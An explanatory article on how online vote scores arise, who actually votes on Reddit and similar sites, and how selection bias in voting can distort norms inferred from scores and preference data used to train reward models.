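# Who votes online, and how that skews the norms inferred from platform reactions

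## What does a vote count say about a community's norms?

Many websites let readers respond to a post, comment or answer with a single click. On Reddit, which consists of thousands of discussion forums called subreddits, the click is an upvote or a downvote. On other sites it is a like, a heart or a thumb. All of these are *reactions*, and the number a platform computes from them, usually upvotes minus downvotes, is the item's *score*. *What Is Reddit?* gives the simple example of a post with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes, which has a score of 8.

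Platforms use scores mainly to decide what to show. Reddit tells people who download its app that voting raises or lowers a post's visibility. But many people also treat a score as a verdict. Reddit writes in its platform rules that moderators shape a community's culture explicitly, through the rules they enforce, and that members shape it implicitly, through votes and discussion. Some researchers infer a community's culture from its votes, and AI developers train models on votes as a record of what people approve of.

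The researchers hope to infer a *norm*, a shared standard of behaviour. A descriptive norm is what people in a group usually do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve of, which may be different. In an office where most people arrive late to meetings and nearly everyone finds it rude, lateness is the descriptive norm and punctuality the injunctive one. On a forum, the number of sarcastic comments is evidence about the descriptive norm, while their scores are evidence about the injunctive norm. The quality of the evidence from scores depends on how the scores came about.

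### How a score comes about

To vote on an item, a person has to see it, read it, decide whether to react, and choose whether to vote up or down. The platform then adds up the votes. The choice of up or down shows approval most directly, but the other four steps also affect the score.

In a hypothetical forum with 10,000 members, a comment reaches 2,000 of them. Half of those read it, one reader in twenty votes, and 70% of the votes are upvotes. That makes 35 upvotes and 15 downvotes, a score of 20. A second comment is just as well liked but sits lower on the page, where only 400 members see it. At the same rates, it gets 7 upvotes and 3 downvotes, a score of 4. The scores differ only because more members saw the first comment, but someone comparing only the scores could wrongly conclude that members strongly prefer it.

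Who sees an item depends on the platform's design, which can change. According to Slashdot's *Reddit Is Getting a 'For You' Feed* (2026), Reddit was rebuilding its homepage in October 2026 around a feed that mixes algorithmic recommendations with posts from communities the user has joined. Posts will then reach more people who never joined the community a post came from.

People who see an item may not read it. On r/unpopularopinion, a subreddit for views that most people supposedly reject, the title of a post has to contain the whole opinion. Eom, Hoang and Oei (2019) explain in *Subreddit r/unpopularopinion* that this means users don't have to open a post to find out what it claims. It also lets them vote on one sentence without reading the argument.

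Most people who read an item never vote on it. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) used complete voting records for 42 million comments on four news sites. About half of the comments had no votes, and only a tenth had ten or more. A score near zero can therefore mean that readers were evenly divided, that they didn't care enough to vote, or that nobody read the item. Some subreddits also disable downvotes, so disapproval there can only show up as missing upvotes.

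The choice of formula in the last step can decide which comment scores higher. The table lists three pairs of vote tallies that Cheng and colleagues used to show the weakness of each simple measure, and adds a weighted measure from Codidact, a network of question-and-answer sites.

| Upvotes / downvotes | Upvote count | Net score | Upvote share | Codidact's weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0.86 |
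| 10 / 20 | 10 | −10 | 33% | 0.35 |
| 4 / 1 | 4 | 3 | 80% | 0.67 |
| 40 / 10 | 40 | 30 | 80% | 0.78 |
| 5 / 0 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0.78 |
| 50 / 45 | 50 | 5 | 53% | 0.53 |

Which comment ranks first depends on the measure. The comment with the most upvotes has 50, but it also has 45 downvotes. The one with 40 upvotes and 10 downvotes has the highest net score. The two unanimous comments tie for the highest share of upvotes, although five votes are weak evidence. A comment with five upvotes and no downvotes has the same net score as the one with 50 upvotes and 45 downvotes, even though only the second divided its voters.

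Codidact's *Answer scoring and ordering* gives an answer's score as (upvotes + z²/2) / (all votes + z²). By default z is two, which amounts to adding two upvotes and two downvotes to every answer before calculating the share of upvotes. This keeps the scores of answers with few votes closer to one half. An answer with 7 upvotes and no downvotes (0.82) ranks above one with 9 upvotes and 2 downvotes (0.73), though both have a net score of 7.

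Cheng and colleagues also asked 66 online workers how they would feel about receiving different combinations of votes. Upvote share accounted for 92% of the variation in the average answers, net score for 88% and upvote count for 41%. The survey measured how people feel about receiving votes, so it doesn't show which measure best tracks a community's approval. Most of the research described below uses net score, which grows with the size of the audience.

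### Whose approval it is

A score records the choices of the people who voted on one item. Those who cite scores usually want to describe a larger group: the community's habitual voters, everyone who reads the community, all users of the platform, or the public. Each larger group requires a further assumption. Generalizing from the item's voters to habitual voters assumes that the item drew a typical crowd. Including all readers assumes that people who vote and people who only read approve of the same things. Including all the platform's users assumes that the community's readers resemble the other users, and including the public assumes that the platform's users resemble everyone else.

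These groups differ greatly in size. In the second quarter of 2026, Reddit had 130.3 million daily visitors, of whom 77.7 million were logged out (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years of open browsing*). Voting requires an account, so about 60% of the daily audience could not have voted without first logging in. According to *AI Is Forcing Reddit To Get Way Worse* (Gach, 2026), the company planned to test compulsory logins outside the United States in late 2026 and extend them to everyone from 2027. Some logged-out readers would then be able to vote, and others would leave.

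A subreddit's users can also differ from the general public in their demographics. In a survey that r/unpopularopinion ran among its own users, cited by Eom and colleagues, 76.7% of respondents were male, 70.8% were White and about three quarters were under 25. These figures may be off because respondents chose to take part. One moderator told the researchers that the opinions on the subreddit's front page had the support of young white men but were still unpopular in general. If so, a high score there could accurately reflect the readers' views and still be a very poor guide to public opinion.

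The people who vote in a community are not always members of it. Any Reddit user can vote in r/unpopularopinion, member or not. When a post did well enough to appear on r/all, a page of popular posts from across the site that Reddit has since decided to retire, outsiders saw it and voted by their own habits. Eom and colleagues think this is one reason why the subreddit's top posts tended to express rather popular opinions. This possibility is a problem for researchers studying norms, because they most like to examine the highest-scored items, and outsiders may have had the most influence on those.

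### What an upvote means

The moderators of r/unpopularopinion ask members to upvote well-written opinions that are unpopular or controversial, and to downvote popular or badly written ones. Eom and colleagues observed the subreddit for three months in 2019 and interviewed ten people, three of them moderators. One interviewee upvoted well-written posts that he disagreed with, but did not downvote popular ones. Another had never heard of the rule and usually upvoted what he agreed with. A third thought that most members also upvoted opinions they shared, favouring those they believed the rest of the world rejected.

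In a single thread, one upvote may mean "I agree" and another "I disagree, but you put it well". The moderators cannot tell them apart because votes are anonymous, and one called a rule about voting "inherently unenforceable". For a while, Reddit's newer layout and mobile app made the problem worse by leaving out the reminder that used to appear when users hovered over the voting buttons. Evidence from ten volunteers is enough to show that both habits existed, but not how common each was.

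Although r/unpopularopinion is an extreme case, operators elsewhere also ask for votes that have little to do with liking a post. Stack Internal, a question-and-answer product for companies, tells users to upvote posts that show research effort and are useful and clear. Codidact tells its members that voting is not for "personal opinions or preferences", and that they should not downvote an answer just because it recommends a tool they hate. To the extent that people comply, an upvote on these sites is a judgment of quality. According to *What Is Reddit?*, an upvote on Reddit in general can mean either that the voter likes the content or at least that they think others should see it.

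### Inferring norms from scores

Researchers have still recovered patterns from scores that look like real norms. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes its theory from the return potential model, which the psychologist Jay Jackson set out in the 1960s. The model plots the approval or disapproval a member can expect against the degree of some behaviour, such as formality. The peak of the curve, known as the point of maximum return, marks the ideal behaviour. Earlier researchers drew such curves with surveys and other qualitative methods, whereas *VALUESCOPE* draws them from Reddit comments in 13 subreddits on gender, politics, science and finance.

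The researchers first built a scale for each behaviour. The language model GPT-4 judged which of two comments was, for example, more polite. A smaller model learned from those judgments, and a comment's place on the scale was the share of comparisons it won. For each subreddit, the researchers then trained another model to predict a comment's net score from its text, the post's title and the time. Given two comments, this model picked the higher-scored one 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

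A plain average of real scores would have been misleading, because communities differ in what their members write. Comments on r/askscience are mostly serious, while those on its parody, r/shittyaskscience, are mostly sarcastic. So the researchers had a language model rewrite each comment to several degrees of the same trait while keeping its content. In their illustration, "ty!" becomes "thank you", formality rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the predicted score rises from 2 to 5. They attribute the three-point rise to the added formality. The basic version of the curve shows the mean predicted score of the N comments in each stretch of the scale, (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ_N) / N. The version that uses rewrites shows the mean change in predicted score.

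In the politics subreddits, the curves are nearly flat from formal to neutral and then fall steeply as comments become more casual. The peak for r/askscience is at serious and supportive comments, which fits its written ban on jokes. This agreement with written rules is decent evidence that the method picks up something about each community.

The rewriting holds a comment's content fixed but does not control for how the votes came about, because the predictor learned from scores that had already passed through all five steps. Suppose jokes draw three times as many reactions as serious remarks, with the same share of upvotes. Their net scores will be three times as high, and the peak will move towards humour even though nobody approves of humour any more than before. Voting habits can also change the height of a curve. Park and colleagues found that the gender subreddits rewarded favoured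 behaviour much more than the politics subreddits did, and they suggest that rules against "disproportionate upvoting" in the politics subreddits may be part of the reason.

*Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) examines highly upvoted comments in 80 subreddits. In both its samples, from 2016 and 2022, humour and relatability were the only values found in at least 60 of the subreddits. Humour may be so widespread because nearly every community values it, or because jokes are quick to read and easy to upvote. High scores alone cannot separate the two explanations.

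Comparing high scores with low ones helps only in part. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise what a community values, using 75,000 Reddit comments. It counts a comment as valued if its score is in the top 5% for its subreddit, and puts it in the opposite class if its score is below the 70th percentile. Many comments in that second class may just have had few readers. Still, a program that ranked comments by how free of toxicity they were did slightly worse than chance at telling the classes apart, so the labels do not just measure politeness.

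Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, relied less on votes. They studied five subreddits for people recovering from opioid use and picked the ten posts in each whose comments varied most in score. For each post, they took the highest- and lowest-scored comments, provided that both offered support and were posted at about the same time. Two coders with experience in clinical substance use research wrote down why members might have preferred one comment to the other, and a third expert helped them settle on a list of norms.

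Matching the comments by time removes some of the difference in exposure. But the coders knew which comment had won, and it is easy to find a reason for a known result. The researchers also drew on the subreddits' 42 written rules and on 61 published articles. They then used the combined list to judge GPT-4's replies and found that about 35% broke the norm against telling people in recovery what to do.

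Another way to address the trouble with votes is to stop relying on them one at a time. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) treats acceptance as building up over time through what persists in a community and what its members engage with. The method places texts in a mathematical space where similar ones lie close together, and takes the crowded regions to be what the community accepts, so one lucky score matters little. But crowding partly reflects what people commonly post, so the method mixes the descriptive norm into the injunctive one.

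### From votes to reward models

AI developers use records of approval to change how models behave. A *reward model* predicts human approval and is trained on *preference data*, which are pairs of responses with the preferred one labeled. It gives each response a score r, and a common formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer response A to response B: 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 in A's favor gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the preferred responses tend to get the higher scores. The developer then uses it to score answers from a second model, such as a chatbot, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Goyal and colleagues point out that a predictor of upvotes can serve as a reward model, and developers have already built preference datasets from forum votes.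 Each pair in such a dataset records which response did better but not why, so a comment that won because more people saw it trains the chatbot in the same way as one that won because people thought it was right.

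## Who votes, and who only reads?

Preference data built from forum votes comes only from people who were allowed to vote and chose to. Most readers don't vote. A site's rules and its users' habits both make it unlikely that voters are a random sample of readers, so their votes probably don't represent the preferences of readers as a whole.

### Who is allowed to vote

Reddit lets only signed-in users vote, which excluded about 60% of its daily visitors in the second quarter of 2026, though some of them surely had accounts. Reddit's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that logged-out users grew by 27% over the year and logged-in users by 7%, which implies that the share of daily visitors who could vote fell from about 45% to 40%. That share may now be rising again. The daily audience stayed the same size in the third quarter, but fewer people were arriving from search engines. The company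 warned that the total could shrink by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter, as Rijo reported in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026). If the audience shrank by 12% and every lost visitor was logged out, 46% of those remaining could vote. Outsiders will have trouble checking this, because Reddit (2026) told investors in July that it would stop publishing logged-in and logged-out figures separately.

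People who search for a repair tip and read one thread probably want something different from it than people who visit the subreddit every day. Daily visitors are more likely to be signed in and able to vote, so scores probably reflect their taste better than the searchers'.

Some sites make users earn voting rights. For most of its history, Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, has required 15 points of reputation to upvote and 125 to downvote. Users earn these points mainly by writing posts that others upvote. Hacker News, a technology forum run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, has long let any account upvote, but only accounts that have received enough upvotes can downvote comments. Under such rules, existing voters help to choose new ones. Someone whose answers the community dislikes may never earn the right to vote against the majority's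 taste, and newer members can often upvote but not downvote.

### How often account holders vote

Platforms usually publish only vote totals, which don't show what people did before voting or how often they read without voting. To find out, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger recruited 309 registered Reddit users through posts in various subreddits (*Consumers and Curators*, 2017). The volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded their clicks, page loads and votes on Reddit from August 2015 to July 2016 whenever they were signed in and not browsing privately. The logs hold 1.8 million interactions.

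About half of the volunteers voted in less than 1% of their interactions. Someone below that rate could still be a voter, since the average volunteer had about 5,800 interactions over the year, and 1% of those would be 58 votes, or roughly one a week. A page listed up to 25 posts, most of which a user would scroll past, so a typical user's *propensity*, the probability that they react to a given item, was probably well below 1%.

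People who were more active on Reddit cast more votes, but votes made up only a slightly larger share of their activity. Total activity accounted for 64% of the variation in the number of votes and only 4% of the variation in the share of interactions that were votes. Vote totals therefore give extra weight to heavy users, even if they are no more inclined to vote than anyone else.

The volunteers were more likely to vote on a post when they saw it in its own subreddit than on their front page or r/all. People who go to a subreddit on purpose may therefore influence its scores more than people who see its posts in a mixed feed. The volunteers were also about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth, so a post's position affects whether it gets any votes.

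In the best-known finding, the volunteers voted on 41,540 posts, and in 73% of cases they had not first opened either the content or the comments. A few very active people could have produced much of that figure, so the results per person are a useful check. Of the participants, 31% looked first less than 20% of the time, and 17% did so at least 80% of the time. The rest were spread fairly evenly in between. Glenski and colleagues had expected frequent voters to be the most likely to vote without looking, but found no correlation between how much people voted and how often they did so without looking.

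People who vote on a post without opening it may still know what it contains, because the headline may be the whole joke or they may have read the article elsewhere. The share of votes cast on unopened posts also depends on the layout. Reddit then showed users a list of headlines, and a feed that displays the full picture or text would lower that share even if users voted no more carefully. But when a post links to a long article, an upvote from someone who read only the headline is little evidence of the article's quality.

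The volunteers chose to take part, all had accounts, and knew that software was recording them, so they were not a random sample of Reddit users. Glenski and colleagues say they therefore studied only how registered users browse and vote, not what they vote for. People willing to install a research extension may well be more involved in Reddit than the average account holder. If so, ordinary account holders vote even less than the volunteers did.

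### How concentrated the votes are

A sample of 309 people is too small to show how votes are spread across a whole site. Mills (2009), in *"Social News" web-sites with democratic interfaces*, analysed every vote on Reddit posts in March 2009, using data supplied by the company. That month, 102,232 accounts cast 3,446,522 votes, excluding almost 890,000 that Reddit's anti-cheating software had rejected. Reddit counted 5,664,590 visitors by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, so the accounts that voted came to 1.8% of visitors.

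That percentage is rough. Many people use several IP addresses, at home, at work and on a phone, which inflates the number of visitors. The records also leave out votes on comments, and the volunteers whom Glenski and colleagues logged cast more than four times as many votes on comments as on posts. Both make voters look rarer than they were. But Reddit automatically gave each new post an upvote from its author, and 37% of the accounts had no other votes. Only about 65,000 accounts, or 1.1% of visitors, had voted on somebody else's post.

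The accounts that did vote were very unequal, as these figures from Mills show. The shares of votes are calculated from his counts.

| Votes cast in March 2009 | Accounts | Share of voting accounts | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 33,589 | 33% | 1% |
| More than 100 | 7,757 | 7.6% | at least 35% |
| More than 500 | 872 | 0.9% | at least 15% |
| More than 1,000 | 171 | 0.2% | at least 5% |

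The last three rows overlap, since an account with more than 1,000 votes also has more than 100. Their shares are minimums, calculated as if each account had only just passed the highest threshold it reached. For the 7,757 accounts with more than 100 votes, that gives 171 × 1,000 + 701 × 500 + 6,885 × 100, or 1.21 million votes. The real share must have been higher, because the busiest account alone cast 23,776 votes, about 767 a day.

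That account's votes were 95% downvotes, and it cast nearly 3% of all the downvotes on Reddit posts that month. Mills suggests that its owner had taken on the job of pushing down posts they thought unworthy. Of the 30 busiest voters, 12 cast more downvotes than upvotes, although upvotes made up 76.5% of all votes on the site. Most accounts (61%) cast only upvotes. All the downvotes came from the other 39%, who were about 0.7% of visitors, so a low score on Reddit in 2009 reflected the dislikes of an especially small group.

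An account can vote only once on a post, so no single user can dominate that post's score. But someone who votes on hundreds of posts affects hundreds of scores, and a researcher who pools those scores to infer a community's norms counts that person hundreds of times.

In a working paper taken from a later thesis, Mills examined how the same votes were spread across posts. The most popular 7.8% of posts received 80% of the votes, and nearly half of all posts got nothing beyond the automatic upvote. In the general subreddit, which shared the site's name, 70% of about 150,000 posts got no other vote, compared with 14% of about 4,300 in r/programming. Mills thinks many of the neglected posts in the general subreddit went unseen.

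The spread of votes across posts roughly follows a power law, in which the number of posts with k votes is proportional to k^−γ. In r/politics, where this formula fitted best, γ was 1.95 for posts with at least 23 votes. Doubling the number of votes multiplies the number of posts by 2^−1.95, or about 0.26, so posts with 200 votes were about a quarter as common as posts with 100. Ordinary posts often had too few votes to show much about what voters thought of them.

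The exact percentages may no longer hold. Reddit was much smaller in early 2009, with about half a million visitors a day, and its audience has since changed. Still, no later study discussed here has a complete record of who cast which votes across the site, so Mills remains the best evidence on how concentrated voting is.

### Posting is a different habit

People who write about online communities call this pattern *participation inequality*, and often sum it up in the 90-9-1 rule, under which 90 of every 100 users only read, 9 contribute occasionally and 1 produces most of the content. Glenski and colleagues describe the rule as the proportion of browsers, editors and creators on Wikipedia, and suggest that the equivalents on a site like Reddit might be people who browse, comment and post.

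The rule doesn't account for voting. A *lurker*, someone who reads a community without posting, may vote every day. In the records from March 2009, 42% of the accounts that voted had submitted no posts, though some may have commented. The rule's 10% of contributors is also far above the share of Reddit's visitors who voted on posts that month. The rule is therefore a poor guide to how many people vote, and studies of who posts don't measure that either.

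Experiments can show what keeps people quiet. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) recruited 520 people in the United States through Reddit advertisements and randomly assigned them to six private subreddits. Over four weeks in the summer of 2024, each group received the same 20 political statements to discuss, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Participants answered surveys before, during and after the discussions, so the researchers also had data on people who never wrote anything.

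The experiment's 5,819 comments came from 331 participants, who wrote about 17 each on average. The most prolific wrote 114. The researchers also collected 62,981 comments that participants made on Reddit outside the experiment's discussions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse* rounds this figure to 62,000. The researchers counted the 189 people who wrote nothing as lurkers only if they answered at least one weekly survey. They judged that the rest had not been paying attention.

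In the experiment, 64% of participants commented, far more than the 90-9-1 rule would predict. That is not surprising, since they had signed up and been paid for a study of political discussion in groups of about 87 people, and more than half described themselves as very interested in politics. The experiment is therefore better evidence about differences between participants than about how many people normally comment.

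To study those differences, the researchers used a two-part model. The first part estimates the chance that someone writes no comments. The second covers only people who wrote at least one, and gives the probability of writing k comments as λ^k e^−λ / (k!(1 − e^−λ)), where λ depends on a trait such as political interest. The model therefore allows a trait to have one effect on whether people comment and a different effect on how many comments they write.

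No demographic trait significantly predicted who stayed silent, but lurkers were more likely than commenters to find the group toxic and polarized, and less likely to find it respectful and knowledgeable. Among people who did comment, men wrote more, as did people with a strong interest in politics and those who said they often commented online. Commenters who saw their group as toxic and polarized also wrote more, even though that view was more common among lurkers.

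The researchers fitted a separate model for each trait, so the results don't show whether men would still have written more than women who were equally interested in politics. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Participants reported their impressions during the discussions, and someone who writes a lot may see more hostility because they get more replies. Comments contained little hostility by the researchers' automated measure, averaging 0.11 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1.

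The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's "spiral of silence" theory predicts that people keep opinions to themselves when they think those opinions are unpopular. They might also be reluctant to upvote them. But among the commenters in this experiment, those who felt further from their group's views wrote more. Most participants were liberals who largely agreed with one another, so the experiment was a limited test of how people behave when outnumbered.

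Oswald and colleagues also tried two ways of making participation more equal. In two of the subreddits, they offered people $2 for each day on which they wrote a serious comment, up to $40. In two others, they reminded people to stay civil and turned on Reddit's automatic moderation settings. The remaining two were the comparison group. Payment reduced the inequality in how much people wrote, though a good deal remained. The civility reminders changed neither participation nor toxicity, but with only two subreddits per treatment and so little toxicity to begin with, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

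Participants in the experiment whose earlier comments had more upvotes than downvotes tended to comment more the next day. Voters may therefore influence who keeps talking as well as whose comments rise to the top. However, the researchers did not assign the votes at random, so people who write popular comments may comment more because they enjoy it.

The paper lists votes among the data collected, but its analysis uses each comment's score, which does not show who voted. The description of the public dataset, *Reddit discussion field experiment* (2025), does not mention votes. Even if the dataset's files include the scores, they could not show whether the silent participants voted, or for what.

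### What is known about voters themselves

None of these studies connects a vote with the age, sex or politics of the person who cast it. Mills had account numbers but no personal details. Glenski and colleagues anonymised their data before it left the volunteers' computers, and did not collect what the volunteers wrote. Oswald and colleagues knew a great deal about their participants, but not how they voted.

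The available demographic figures describe groups other than voters, so averaging them would not show who votes. They also disagree. Mills cites a 2008 report that 80% of Reddit's users were male and over three quarters had at least a bachelor's degree, but warns that its methods are unknown. In the 2024 experiment, 48% of participants were male, the average age was 43, and most placed themselves left of centre. Three quarters of the r/unpopularopinion users who answered that subreddit's own survey were under 25. Reddit's audience may have changed between these counts, subreddits attract different people, and each method reached different users.

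Voters plausibly resemble commenters in their political interest, since someone who cares about an issue has more reason both to write about it and to vote on it. Other findings about commenters may not apply to voters. Several participants in the experiment said they "could not add anything", and some felt "intimidated by the sophistication" of the discussion, but neither feeling need stop anyone from clicking an arrow. A hostile discussion may also discourage commenting more than voting, because a comment can attract an attack, whereas nobody can reply to an anonymous vote. Votes might therefore represent an unknown number of quiet readers whom the comments miss.

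Anonymity also hides how much the voters on different items overlap. If two posts in a subreddit have 50 upvotes each, the same 50 people may have voted for both, or 100 different people may have cast one vote each. A researcher who studies a subreddit's top posts can't tell whether the scores come from thousands of occasional voters or a few hundred regulars. Reddit could count votes per account, as it allowed Mills to do, but researchers can't learn anything about an account's owner from its number, and one person can have several accounts. To learn more, researchers would need volunteers willing to answer a questionnaire and install a browser extension that logs their votes. They could then compare the people who voted on a post with those who saw it and scrolled past.

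## How far can unequal voting move an inferred norm?

Without data on readers who don't vote, nobody can say how much their opinions differ from voters' opinions, but we can still calculate how much a given difference would change the inferred norm. Even a modest gap in voting rates can make a minority view look like the majority's.

### The odds formula

Suppose that a share p of a comment's readers approve of it and the rest disapprove. Approvers vote at rate a, always up, and disapprovers vote at rate d, always down. Upvotes are then proportional to p × a and downvotes to (1 − p) × d. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of approval among voters, meaning the number of approvers for each disapprover:

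odds among voters = p/(1 − p) × a/d

The odds of approval among voters are the odds among readers multiplied by a/d, where a is the share of approvers who vote and d is the share of disapprovers who vote. If 10,000 people read a comment and 40% approve of it, the readers' odds are 4,000 to 6,000, or 2 to 3. If 5% of approvers and 2% of disapprovers vote, a/d is 2.5 and the voters' odds are 5 to 3. The comment gets 200 upvotes and 120 downvotes, so 62.5% of voters approve of it, compared with 40% of readers.

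Those rates are higher than is typical on Reddit, but only their ratio matters. Rates of 0.5% and 0.2% would produce 20 upvotes and 12 downvotes, which is still 62.5% upvotes. The table shows the apparent approval for other ratios.

| True approval | a/d = 0.5 | a/d = 1.5 | a/d = 2.5 | a/d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 14% | 22% | 36% |
| 40% | 25% | 50% | 62.5% | 77% |
| 70% | 54% | 78% | 85% | 92% |
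| 95% | 90% | 97% | 98% | 99% |

The error is largest when opinion is fairly evenly divided. For a ratio r above 1, it can be at most (√r − 1)/(√r + 1), which is 10 percentage points for a ratio of 1.5 and 22.5 points for a ratio of 2.5. The example is therefore close to the worst case for its ratio.

The ratio can also be below 1. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (2016) compares reviews that customers of four online retailers wrote unprompted with reviews they wrote after receiving an email request. The unprompted reviews averaged 3.88 stars and the prompted ones 4.3, which suggests that unhappy customers were more likely to write a review without being asked. Voting may work differently, since it takes less effort than a review. On sites where new members can upvote but not downvote, the rules raise the ratio.

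Vote counts don't reveal how likely approvers are to vote relative to disapprovers, because people who don't vote leave no record of their opinion. If 62.5% of votes are upvotes, true approval is 36% when approvers are three times as likely to vote as disapprovers, and 83% when disapprovers are three times as likely to vote.

### What 320 votes are worth

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a way to compare a skewed sample with a random one. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proved that the error of any sample average is the product of three terms:

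error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, which for a comment is the share of readers who vote. The spread of opinion, σ, is √(p(1 − p)) when each person either approves or disapproves. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between voting and approving across all readers, including those who don't vote. The identity holds whatever leads people to vote, as long as each vote records the voter's real opinion. It would not hold on r/unpopularopinion, where some people upvote opinions they reject.

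In the example, 320 of 10,000 readers vote, so f is 3.2% and the middle term is 5.5. The spread is 0.49 and the error is 0.225, which makes the correlation 0.225/(5.5 × 0.49), or about 0.08. The middle term multiplies the correlation and is large whenever few people vote, so even a correlation that many researchers would dismiss as small can produce a substantial error.

Meng then asks how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate estimate. This *effective sample size* is roughly σ² divided by the squared error. Here it is 0.24/0.0506, or about 4.7, so asking five random readers whether they approve would estimate the share of all readers who do about as accurately as counting all 320 votes.

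More votes don't make the estimate more accurate if they arrive in the same proportions. For yes-or-no opinions, the effective sample size can also be written as (f/(a − d))²/(p(1 − p)). Doubling both voting rates doubles both f and a − d, so the effective sample size stays the same. Even if every approver and 40% of disapprovers voted, the comment would get 4,000 upvotes and 2,400 downvotes. Nearly two thirds of the readers would have voted, but apparent approval would still be 62.5%, and the votes would still be only as informative as about five random answers.

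The usual margin of error shrinks from about 5 points with 320 votes to about 1 point with 6,400. Both ranges miss the true figure of 40%, but the larger sample looks much more trustworthy, a problem Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

A slight skew in who responds can make an enormous sample only about as accurate as a small random one. From a large online survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support. In a combined poll of 1% of eligible voters, this would mean that about 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered and 1.05% of everyone else did. The poll would have 2.3 million answers but be only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

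### The vaccine surveys

Researchers can rarely check a large voluntary sample against the truth, but in 2021 they could use vaccination records. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One survey recruited Facebook users and got about 250,000 responses a week. By May it overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, was 14 points too high. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed a panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, and was off by about 4 points.

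According to Harvard (2021), the Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70% in late May, when the CDC's figure was 53%. By the odds formula, vaccinated adults would have to have been about twice as likely as unvaccinated ones to answer. This assumes that people answered truthfully and ignores the survey's weighting, which adjusted for age and gender but not for education or race. The CDC's figure may also have been wrong, but a 5% error in either direction would still leave the survey between 14 and 20 points too high. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the survey's 250,000 weekly responses were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

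The same thing happened in India. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that the 25,000 responses the Facebook survey typically received there each week were about as informative as 2 random ones, while about 2,700 responses to a more conventional survey were as informative as 9 random ones.

The word "paradox" has caused some confusion. In a 2021 blog post, *Unrepresentative big surveys*, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected that a smaller survey with the same recruitment would have been just as biased. The Nature team agreed in an exchange included in the post. A larger sample reduces random error but leaves bias unchanged, so bias makes up more of the total error.

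Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the Facebook survey, raised a more serious objection in *Big data, big problems*, their reply to an early draft. They argued that the tiny effective sample size applies only to estimating a level, such as the national vaccination rate, and that they had designed the survey to find trends and compare places. In their simulation, matching the survey's ranking of the states would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

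The final paper partly supports them. The rank correlation between the survey's ordering of the states and the CDC's (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) rose from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May, when the states differed more from one another and were easier to rank. The survey did worse on trends because its error grew from a few points in January to 17 points in May, which exaggerated the rise in vaccination. Reinhart and Tibshirani showed that the error can grow this way as vaccination spreads, even if nobody becomes more or less willing to answer.

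If the skew is similar for all comments, votes may likewise be good enough to rank them but almost useless for estimating what share of readers approve of each one.

### When the less popular comment wins

Reward models learn from pairs, so their developers need only the order of two comments, which unequal voting can reverse. Suppose comments A and B have 10,000 readers each. A appeals to 70% of its readers, and 1% of those who like it vote, as do 1% of the rest. It gets 70 upvotes, 30 downvotes and a net score of 40. B appeals to only 50%, but 5% of those who like it vote, compared with 1% of the rest. It gets 250 upvotes, 50 downvotes and a net score of 200.

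A developer who marks the higher-scored comment as preferred will choose B, although more readers like A. Comparing the share of upvotes gives the same result, since B has 83% and A has 70%. Keeping only pairs with a wide gap in scores is a natural precaution against chance results, but it doesn't exclude this pair, because the gap is wide.

B can win even if its fans vote at a much lower rate than that. It wins on net score when more than 1.8% of them vote, and on upvote share when more than about 2.3% do. Between those rates, the two measures disagree. At 2%, B has 100 upvotes and 50 downvotes, so it beats A on net score by 50 to 40 but loses on upvote share by 67% to 70%.

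Such reversals would partly cancel out over thousands of pairs if they were random, but not if the comments with enthusiastic fans have something in common, such as in-jokes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with preference data, warns that biases in the data "can easily be passed to the final model".

Net score ranks two comments by how many readers like each one if the comments have equally large audiences and everyone votes at the same rate on both. The ranking also holds when approvers vote more often than disapprovers, as long as each group's rate is the same for both comments. But a score of zero then no longer marks an even split. If 5% of approvers and 2% of disapprovers vote, any comment that more than 29% of readers like will have a positive score.

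Upvote share can tolerate more. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, give a rule from epidemiology for comparing two groups when some people are missing from the data. Applied to votes, it becomes:

observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (a/d for A) / (a/d for B)

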